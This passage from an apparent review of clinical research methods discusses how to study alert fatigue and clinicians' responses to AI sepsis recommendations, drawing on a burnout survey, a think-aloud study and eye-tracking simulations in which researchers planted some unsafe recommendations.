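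The number of messages can still matter for some types of message. *Association of physician burnout with perceived EHR work stress*, a survey of 627 physicians, found higher odds of burnout among those who felt more stressed by the record system and among those who received more messages about reauthorizing prescriptions. Each of those messages requires some work, while many other notifications need only a glance.

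None of these studies concerns predictive alerts, and burnout is not the same as alert fatigue. Physicians may read sepsis alerts carefully or close them unread whether or not they are burned out, so a hospital can't use a burnout survey to find out whether staff are missing true alerts.

### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work, so researchers don't have to rely on what participants remember afterwards. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, used this method with 24 intensive care clinicians, who worked through real patient cases with an AI system that recommended treatments for sepsis. Some clinicians ignored the recommendations and some relied on them. Others considered each recommendation before accepting or rejecting it as a whole. Many negotiated, following one part of the advice while rejecting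 or delaying another.

For example, a physician might give the recommended fluids but wait an hour before starting a drug to raise blood pressure. If an analyst has to classify this response as accepted or overridden, the label will omit most of what the physician decided. The same could happen if a sepsis alert suggests cultures, lactate and antibiotics together, and the physician orders the tests but waits for the results before prescribing.

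The study shows how clinicians disagree with AI advice when they are paying attention to it, which makes it a useful comparison with fatigued clinicians. It can't show how often fatigue occurs on a ward, because the clinicians had come to look at the recommendations, and having to explain their reasoning probably made them think harder than they would when an alert interrupts other work. Researchers also found that explanations generally increased clinicians' confidence in the AI, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at spotting bad advice.

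### Tracking where clinicians look

Eye tracking tests attention more directly, because it doesn't depend on what clinicians say. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating simulated patients with sepsis. After assessing each patient, they told a nurse what doses of fluid and noradrenaline they wanted for the next hour. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and could change their doses. The researchers had made some recommendations safe and others unsafe.

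Physicians paid more attention to the unsafe recommendations, so they were not just glancing at everything. However, their reports of how useful the AI's explanations were did not correlate with how much attention they had given them. This is a reason not to rely on self-reports alone, including reports of alert fatigue.

Eye-tracking glasses have practical limits. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians wore the glasses connected to a laptop in a backpack, and researchers could use data only from those whose pupils the glasses could detect and who passed a calibration test. Most people wearing this equipment would remain aware that they were being observed.

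A clinician can also look at an alert without taking it in. If a nurse closes a true sepsis alert without ever looking at the risk score, she can't have weighed the score in her decision. But neither a long look nor a long dwell time proves that she considered it. Researchers could show her the recording right after the simulation and ask what she was thinking, while she still had a fair chance of remembering. To look for fatigue, they could add eye tracking to simulations that vary the number of false alerts.
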